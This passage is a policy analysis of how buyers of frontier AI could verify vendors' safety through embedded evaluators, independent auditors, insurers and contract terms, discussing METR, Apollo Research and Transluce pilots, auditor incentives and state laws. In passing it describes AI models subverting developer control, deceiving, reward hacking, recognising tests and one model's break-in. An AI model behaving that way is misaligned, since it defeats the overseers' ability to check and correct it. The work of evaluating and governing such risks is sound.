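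Buyers can read METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

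The redactions were small in 2025, and the contrast is uncomfortable. The deeper an evaluator looks, the more of its evidence is commercially valuable, so buyers may have to take a larger share of the evidence on trust as access improves. Vendors have some reason to be cautious. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

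### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors in September. One principle, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

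METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample versions of the model from that run and read the monitoring records, and within those limits it sets its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and remarks that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. A coalition should probably not count Goodfire's work as an outside check.

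Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They can use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and study many earlier test transcripts. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got.

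The published terms can be set beside those for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of print | Any non-public information | Confidential information; staff statements it won't confirm | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
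| What the evaluator can say about the gaps | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Requests refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The last row matters most to a buyer who will never see the evidence. All three evaluators can tell readers that something is missing and whether it was important. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. A coalition could apply that rule itself by treating a refusal named in a published report as a failure to meet the condition.

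Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which may do harm before any customer sees them. Its staff will have access to at least one of these models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above OpenAI's executives and also hears disputes they can't settle. The coalition will not see those findings.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, and thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House accord. But he objects that OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's stronger promise, which looks to him like a retreat. He also reports that former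 OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

### Building the assessment around claims

Apollo Research organises its pilot around its four claims about subversion, which cover training, evaluations, internal use and detection. Six people will work at OpenAI and publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining three claims.

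Each claim needs different evidence, so the evaluator can work out in advance what to ask for. If OpenAI withholds the logs of internal use, for example, the evaluator can mark the claim about internal use as unassessed and keep the assessment of the claim about training. If the report gives only a general verdict that the model seems safe, readers can't tell which part of that verdict a missing document would have affected.

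The arrangement also suits a coalition, which could require an evaluator's finding on each claim and decide beforehand how to treat "could not assess". Some claims are easier to check than others. Records can show whether a monitor flagged an attempt last month, but testing the claim that "strong evaluations do not elicit subversion" has every weakness of behavioural tests, including that models may know they are being tested.

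OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

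This rule is defensible because one engineer may misremember or know only part of a project. But employees are often the only people who know that a written procedure was skipped. If the evidence is a private conversation that OpenAI won't confirm, the reader learns only that the company declined to attest to something.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also hesitate to talk. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

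OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

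An outsider can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company has to be able to act against staff who leak secrets, and deep access for evaluators depends partly on everyone keeping those secrets. But the effect on evaluators may be the same either way. An engineer who believes colleagues lost their jobs over how they spoke to METR will probably be more careful with the next evaluator, who then sees less than the written terms allow. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at the highest levels of assurance. A coalition would have reason to ask for them much sooner, in the form of a written list of what staff may discuss with an evaluator without further permission.

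### Who can end the access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and answers no. The essay objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

Gyges questions METR's closeness to AI companies, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The worry is fair, but METR's reviews since then count somewhat against it. In November, METR published the view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, a conclusion that was inconvenient for the company.

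METR's staff size limits what it can examine more than what it can conclude. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying one question. They could not also have checked every release, every internal deployment and the storage of the weights, which is roughly what a company-wide audit requires.

The point about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have legal powers, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally, so outsiders would have little basis for enforcing that commitment. Transluce's published terms give it a way to raise complaints but no right to stay if OpenAI wants to end the pilot. An evaluator can still publish that it was shut out. How much that harms the vendor depends on whether customers have made their purchases conditional on the evaluator's access, which a coalition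 of large customers could do.

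## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Each vendor currently picks its own outside evaluators and negotiates their terms, so a coalition that relies on their reports is trusting people whose next contract depends on the company they examined. A public authority, an insurer or the coalition itself could choose and pay the evaluator instead, and there is evidence from other industries about how much difference that makes.

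### Why a paid auditor goes easy on a client

An auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing the client. Suppose the client's future business is worth *V* to the auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by *q*. A lenient report has its own risk. If someone exposes it, which happens with probability *d*, the auditor suffers a loss *L* in fines, reputation and other clients. Leniency pays when

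*qV* > *dL*.

If the client is worth $1 million to the auditor and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $300,000 on average. To keep the auditor honest, *L* would have to exceed $30 million if the chance of exposure were 1 per cent, but only $1.5 million if it were 20 per cent.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a large *L* before the Enron scandal, but it still approved Enron's books, and it collapsed as a result. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. People who defend paid auditing usually point to the size of *L*, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an advocacy group's article, gives Andersen as its example. For an auditor of AI companies, *d* is probably small, because catastrophes are rare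 and outsiders seldom see the evidence behind a report.

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that even honest auditors unconsciously read ambiguous evidence in favour of whoever pays them. An AI evaluator could easily do the same when deciding whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

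Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent technical colleges then visited some of the plants and repeated about a fifth of the readings, and the auditors knew in advance that their work might be checked. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

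The old system provided almost no useful information. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen numbers that would pass.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Poor training or equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the false readings.

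Emissions also fell at the plants with the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the regulator could fine them or shut them down. A coalition shouldn't expect a similar effect if its members keep buying regardless of what the evaluator reports.

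Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or repeated readings would achieve alone. These measures also differ in how well they would transfer to AI. A second team can rerun a named test on the same version of a model, or look again at a sample of release records. But if the two teams disagree about whether the overall risk is "very low", the coalition has no measurement to settle the matter. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and only a handful of organisations can currently audit frontier models.

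### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, had a similar conflict of interest. Before the financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one whose answer it liked. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A, its top rating, in 2006. The agencies had also misjudged the housing market, so the conflict of interest explains only part of the downgrades.

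Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how competition affected corporate bond ratings in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting default.

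Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the question in 2015. They argued that the industries where Fitch had grown also differed in other ways, and after accounting for this, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. So it is uncertain whether competition made the ratings worse. But neither study gives much support to the idea that competition for clients makes a paid verifier stricter, which several current proposals for AI depend on.

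### Licensed verifiers

Under these proposals, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI companies achieve them. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, welcomed a federal bill in July 2026 as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators and can update their methods faster.

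That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It went to committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill provides for two kinds of audit.

A company with revenue above $50 million that spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have a right to see records, systems and staff, although the company could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the premises.

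For the largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, the bill adds continuous assessment by a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft first. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

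The bill would strengthen some deterrents to leniency and weaken another. Officials could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would raise *d*, as repeated readings did in Gujarat. They would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. But the bill would lower *L* by making a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. The ban on fees tied to results would leave *q* much as it was, because a company could pay this year's auditor in full and hire a more lenient one next year.

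The standard is also a problem. Safeguards count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability of each. An IVO would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which neither a clean record nor expert opinion can establish precisely, and it could easily skew such an imprecise estimate in a client's favour.

Several states have passed laws of their own:

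| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in January 2028 | Requires yearly outside audits of large vendors |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Lets the state designate IVOs, which vendors may use or ignore |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by January 2029 | Requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register |
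| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Enacted; pilot starts in July 2027 | Tries out verification by up to five approved bodies |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Orders a study of how to license IVOs |

Illinois is the only one of the four states that requires vendors to be audited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Illinois law goes further than California's and New York's in this respect. It applies to frontier vendors with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026) confirms the starting date of 1 January 2028.

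Under the Illinois law, the vendor hires the auditor, who must not have a financial interest in the vendor. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the vendor must publish a redacted report within 30 days, and private parties cannot sue under the act. A coalition will therefore be able to read the reports for free, but it would need its own contract to act on them.

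California's SB 813 became law, although an essay from July 2026 describes the bill as having failed. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announced the signing, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is dated 9 September. The Transparency Coalition's October article also lists the bill among the year's new laws.

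The law that passed is much weaker than the bill its critics had in mind. Under an earlier version, recorded in the amendments collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing an injury case would have presumed that a certified vendor had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final text, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Vendors don't have to hire an IVO, and an IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees as long as they don't depend on the result.

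The legislature also weakened the companion law, AB 1405, before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a vendor later therefore has a reason to please it during the audit.

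Connecticut's pilot is part of a broader law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to the legislature's official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), the pilot will test whether third parties can check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and an evaluation and recommendations will follow. The pilot will start on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an auditing firm. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission for recommendations, which could lead to a licensing bill in 2027.

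Congress could override some of these requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the FRONTIER Act is meant to override, though states could still set rules for their own purchases. A state government could then join a buyer coalition even if it could no longer require audits by law.

### An independent auditor with the wrong task

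An independent audit is of little use if it examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or end up protecting AI companies more than the public. An effective scheme therefore has to base its scope on where harm arises, and it should not let a vendor use a pass mainly as a legal defence.

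CDT's example of poor scope is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but nobody outside the companies could tell.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that an evaluation has to measure what the assessor thinks it measures, and that the assessor has to anticipate how people will use or misuse the system. Both are technically hard. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. Changing who pays the evaluator solves none of these problems. The Illinois audit, for example, compares a vendor's conduct with a framework that the vendor wrote, so a vendor with a vague framework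 should find it easier to pass.

### Insurers as verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks licensing will not remove the conflict of interest. In his July essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026), he compares IVOs to rating agencies and predicts that vendors will shop for the most lenient one. A government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess them. Weil argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to outsource the work.

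Judging by Gujarat, he seems to overstate this a little. Checking a random fifth of an auditor's readings takes far less capacity than doing all the audits, and the engineers who did the checks came from outside the regulator. But his argument holds for judgements that nobody can check by repeating a measurement.

Weil proposes a law requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance, with the insurer acting as verifier. The insurer profits from judging the risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if the premium is too low and loses the customer if it is too high. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent evaluator, who would then answer to an insurer with money at stake. Because its capital is at risk for the whole term of the policy, the insurer also has a reason to keep monitoring the AI company and to demand repairs.

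Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests the safety of electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today, which looks like the usual conflict of interest. He argues that the arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might burn, so they insist on a mark they can trust.

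This explanation is awkward for a buyer coalition because much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on outsiders, as it did in the Claude break-ins. Customers will press for a reliable service and for the safety of their own data. They have weaker reasons to pay for protecting outsiders, unless their shareholders, staff or regulators ask for it.

Insurers have no past claims for AI catastrophes, but Weil points out that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that an insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to sell coverage. Insurers would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give vendors a financial reason to be open.

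Weil concedes, however, that premiums will not reflect the most extreme losses. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in capital, and a vendor it insures has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so it will base the premium on its own expected loss of $10 million a year, or 1 per cent of the total. For losses beyond the insurer's capital, Weil accepts that it has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

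To fill the gap, he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have public authorities oversee the risks that premiums leave out. All frontier companies might share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and courts could award punitive damages after near-misses. He also argues that the precautions against insurable losses, such as tighter containment and protection against model theft, are largely the ones that would prevent a catastrophe. That is plausible for security, but less convincing for a misaligned model that causes no insurable losses before it causes a catastrophe.

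### The coalition as paymaster

A coalition doesn't have to wait for any of these laws. It could hire the evaluator itself, as some clothing brands do with factory inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. Split equally among 200 members, the cost is small:

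| Audit | Total for one vendor | Per member, one vendor | Per member, five vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1,500 to $3,000 | $7,500 to $15,000 |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | $5,000 or more | $25,000 or more |

If a second team repeated a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, and this raised the price by a fifth, an AAL-2 audit of one vendor would cost each member about $6,000. For a company that spends $2 million a year with that vendor, this is 0.3 per cent of the bill. It would still be under 1 per cent if the true cost were three times the estimate.

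Free-riding is a more serious financial problem than the size of the fee, because a company outside the coalition can read a published report without paying for it. Rating agencies had the same problem when investors paid them. They began charging issuers around 1970, and one common explanation is that photocopiers had made ratings easy to share. A coalition can make the fee a condition of membership and give members the full findings before it publishes a summary. With each member paying a few thousand dollars, it could also afford to let some companies ride free.

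Paying the evaluator would not make the coalition neutral. A member that has built its products around one vendor's model may not want a finding that would force it to switch. Before 2008, many investors had their own reasons to want generous ratings, because regulations made triple-A securities easier to hold. A coalition could protect the evaluator from its members by appointing it for several years at a fixed fee and agreeing in advance to publish its conclusions. The evaluator would then keep its fee and its appointment for the full term even if it wrote a harsh report.

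All this assumes that the evaluator has access to the vendor's systems and staff. Paying an evaluator, whatever the fee, does not give it the right to read a vendor's logs, examine its weights or interview its engineers. The FRONTIER Act would create a right of access, but only for auditors and IVOs that the vendor had hired. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists guaranteed access as an open question even for a proposed national body.

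Vendors have good reasons to reject some evaluators, since secrets can leak and some coalition members may be competitors. But a vendor that can reject any evaluator can keep doing so until the coalition proposes a lenient one, so the vendor in effect makes the choice even though the coalition pays. Parties to an arbitration often deal with this problem by each striking names from an agreed list. A coalition and a vendor could do the same with, say, six evaluators and draw one at random from those left, although it might be hard to find six qualified ones today.

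The vendor's power to end access also affects evaluators who take no money from the vendor, such as METR, which has historically relied on donations. For them, *V* in the leniency calculation stands for future access instead of future fees, and the inequality is the same. A coalition that pays the evaluator but lets the vendor end access at will has removed only part of the conflict of interest. It also needs the vendor to agree to a fixed period of access, and it should get this agreement before its members sign, while they can still easily buy elsewhere.

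## How a safety condition is enforced through a contract

A vendor's promise of access, like any other safety condition, is useful only if the vendor loses something by breaking it. Several kinds of contract clause can impose such a loss. They differ mainly in how much a customer has to prove first.

### Six clauses and what each side must prove

Suppose a vendor must run named tests before each release, and an outside evaluator must confirm that it did. The party alleging a breach normally has to prove it, so most of the burden of proof falls on the customer.

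| Clause | What it does | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The vendor promises that a statement is true | The customer: that the statement was false and what it lost as a result |
| Audit right | The customer's evaluator may inspect records or systems | The customer: that it made a proper request and the vendor refused |
| Duty to notify | The vendor must report certain events by a deadline | The customer: that the event happened, that the vendor knew and that the deadline passed |
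| Service credit | The bill falls by a set amount when a measurement misses its target | The customer: only what the agreed measurement was |
| Suspension | The customer stops using the service, and paying for it, for a time | The customer: that an agreed trigger occurred. The vendor: that it has fixed the problem |
| Termination | The customer leaves before the contract ends | For breach, the customer: a serious breach that the vendor failed to repair. For convenience, nobody: nothing |

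A warranty is awkward for safety, although it looks like the strongest of these. A customer who can show that the vendor skipped a test must still show what loss resulted, and there is usually none until the model causes harm.

A coalition can ease its burden of proof by making receipt of a document the condition. For example, members might owe nothing for a new model until they receive the evaluator's signed report. If no report comes, the vendor has to show that it sent one. This doesn't help if the report arrives on time but is too lenient.

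Cloud companies commonly give service credits for downtime, such as 10 per cent off the month's bill if a service was available less than 99.9 per cent of the time. A coalition could negotiate similar credits for any safety condition with a date or a count, such as 1 per cent off the bill for each day that the evaluator's report is late.

A vendor's duty to notify buyers of an incident usually starts only when the vendor discovers it, which can be months later. Anthropic, for example, did not identify a January break-in by one of its models until August. If a clause had required notice within three days of discovery, Anthropic could have met the deadline by notifying buyers seven months after the break-in. The clause should therefore also require the vendor to search its logs at set intervals, and an evaluator can check whether it does.

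Of these rights, only termination for convenience lets a customer act on something it has observed but could not prove to an arbitrator.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *c* be what the vendor saves by breaching a condition, and *F* the penalty. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the coalition penalises a vendor that has breached, and *p*₀ the chance that it penalises one that has complied, perhaps because of a faulty test. A compliant vendor expects to lose *p*₀*F*. A vendor in breach expects to lose *p*₁*F* but saves *c*. If it cares only about money, it complies only if

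(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F* ≥ *c*.

If a breach saves a vendor $50 million and the penalty is $500 million, the probability of a penalty must be at least 0.10 higher for a vendor in breach than for a compliant one. A coalition that penalises 12 per cent of vendors in breach and 2 per cent of compliant ones just meets this requirement. A coalition that detects every breach but never imposes a penalty has a *p*₁ of zero, because *p*₁ is the probability that a vendor in breach is penalised.

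The gap depends heavily on the kind of condition. In each of these cases, a breach saves the vendor $50 million:

| Condition | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Gap | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the release procedure; an auditor samples the records | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 | $125 million |
| Work hard on alignment; a test judges the model | 0.110 | 0.092 | 0.018 | $2.8 billion |
| The same, but every model recognises the test | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | None |

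In the first case, *p*₁ comes from the earlier example of an auditor who samples 20 of 200 release decisions. Clerical errors might cause a compliant vendor to be penalised 1 per cent of the time. If the vendor chooses the 20 decisions, *p*₁ drops to about 1 per cent as well, and the gap between the two probabilities disappears.

The second case is harder because a vendor can choose how much to spend on alignment but not whether its model ends up aligned. Suppose $50 million of extra work lowers the chance of a misaligned model from 50 to 40 per cent, and that misaligned models fail the test 20 per cent of the time and aligned ones 2 per cent. A vendor that skips the work then fails 11 per cent of the time, and one that does it fails 9.2 per cent. To make the work worthwhile, the penalty would have to be so large that even a vendor that did the work would lose about $256 million on average,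 so no sensible vendor would sign the contract.

In the third case, the test can't distinguish vendors that meet the safety condition from those that don't, so the penalty falls at random. A $500 million penalty costs every vendor $25 million on average. Raising the penalty to $5 billion raises that average to $250 million for compliant and noncompliant vendors alike. The larger penalty may even do harm, because it gives vendors a stronger reason to train their models to pass the test.

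The inequality leaves out vendors that would comply because they believe in the condition, and it counts damage to a vendor's reputation only if *F* includes it. Accounting for both still wouldn't make a condition on alignment enforceable, because a breach that nobody can detect can't damage a vendor's reputation.

### What the vendors' standard terms promise

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no warranty about the safety of its models. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 goes slightly further.

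| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | That it has authority to sign and breaks none of its own corporate rules by doing so | That the services match their documentation in all material respects |
| Disclaims | Accuracy, completeness and fitness for a particular purpose | Fitness for a particular use, accuracy of content and the correction of defects |
| Caps damages at | Fees from the past 12 months, except for intellectual property claims | The same, with further exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
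| Audit right | None in the main terms | A copy of the latest security audit reports, once a year |
| Customer may leave early | At any time | After a serious breach that OpenAI fails to repair, if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or shortly after certain changes for the worse |

OpenAI has since updated its agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. A summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same 12-month cap and binding minimum commitments.

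Neither document gives customers a right to inspect the vendor. Anthropic's terms instead require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the service. OpenAI's audit reports cover its security controls rather than how its models behave, and they are confidential. A customer may share them only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need them, so a coalition member could not simply pass its copy to the others. The agreement also forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without permission, so a member that announced it was leaving over a safety breach might itself violate the agreement.

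Both companies send disputes to binding arbitration. Anthropic's terms rule out class actions, so thirty members with the same complaint would probably each have to bring a separate case. Under the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, two union federations could take a brand to arbitration over repairs at many factories.

The damages cap also limits *F*. If 200 members each spend $2 million a year with a vendor, they can recover at most $400 million in total. In theory, that deters a $50 million breach if the gap is at least 0.125. But members can recover only losses they can prove, and both vendors exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a replacement service.

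The coalition could ask for a fixed sum per breach so that it wouldn't have to prove its losses. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under that law, a vendor can invalidate such a clause by showing that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. Most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the coalition, so the members' expected losses might be too small to justify a sum of $500 million.

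Anthropic's terms may give customers a way to enforce its safety framework. In them, Anthropic promises to comply with all laws that apply to providing its services. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large vendors to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Anthropic ignored its framework, a customer could argue that it had broken the contract as well as the law. But an arbitrator might decide that the law doesn't concern the service the customer bought, and the liability cap would apply in any case.

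Big customers often negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public, so the standard terms mainly show where negotiations start. OpenAI's agreement already contains a clause that a coalition could adapt. It lets a customer leave if OpenAI materially weakens the security measures it must follow. But the customer must give notice within five business days of the change, which leaves very little time to discover it. A coalition could ask for the same right when a vendor weakens its safety policy, with ninety days to use it.

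### When a vendor rewrites its own policy

A vendor can hardly object to a contract that only requires it to follow its own published safety policy, but such a contract may protect the buyer less than it appears to. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A customer whose contract referred to that policy in January 2026 might have felt well protected.

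On 24 February Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. The new version dropped the promise to pause, as GovAI explains, and turned a demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and it added public risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" and the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

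Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Some revisions strengthened outside checks. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Others changed what counts as crossing a threshold. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider its threshold for automated research crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

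The effect on the customer depends on how the contract refers to the vendor's policy. If the vendor must follow its policy "as amended from time to time", Anthropic committed no breach in February, because the condition changed along with the policy. If the contract had version 2.2 attached, Anthropic would still have to keep the old promise to this customer. A company can't pause training for one customer and continue for the rest, so a single contract of this kind would bind the whole business, and vendors will resist signing it.

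A customer whose contract doesn't mention the policy is even worse off. Anthropic's standard terms list the documents that make up the agreement, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is not among them. The terms also supersede all other understandings about the services. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees never described the earlier commitment as depending on what competitors did. A customer who relied on conversations like these would have a hard time enforcing what they were told.

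Customers may also get no warning that a safety policy is changing. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its commercial terms, but it may publish a new safety policy on the day the policy takes effect.

An older case involved a much smaller breach. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat certain evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic gave a fair reason, that rushed evaluations are worse. But an arbitrator could easily have ruled on the old deadline, and the same delay would not have breached the revised policy.

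A workable clause probably lets the vendor change its policy with, say, 60 days' notice, but allows members to leave without paying if the vendor removes any item on an agreed list. Without the list, the parties would argue over whether the new policy was weaker. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. Anthropic could answer that its existing safeguards stayed in place. An arbitrator would have to weigh these views to decide whether version 3.0 was "materially weaker", but could check whether it still contained the promise to pause just by reading it.

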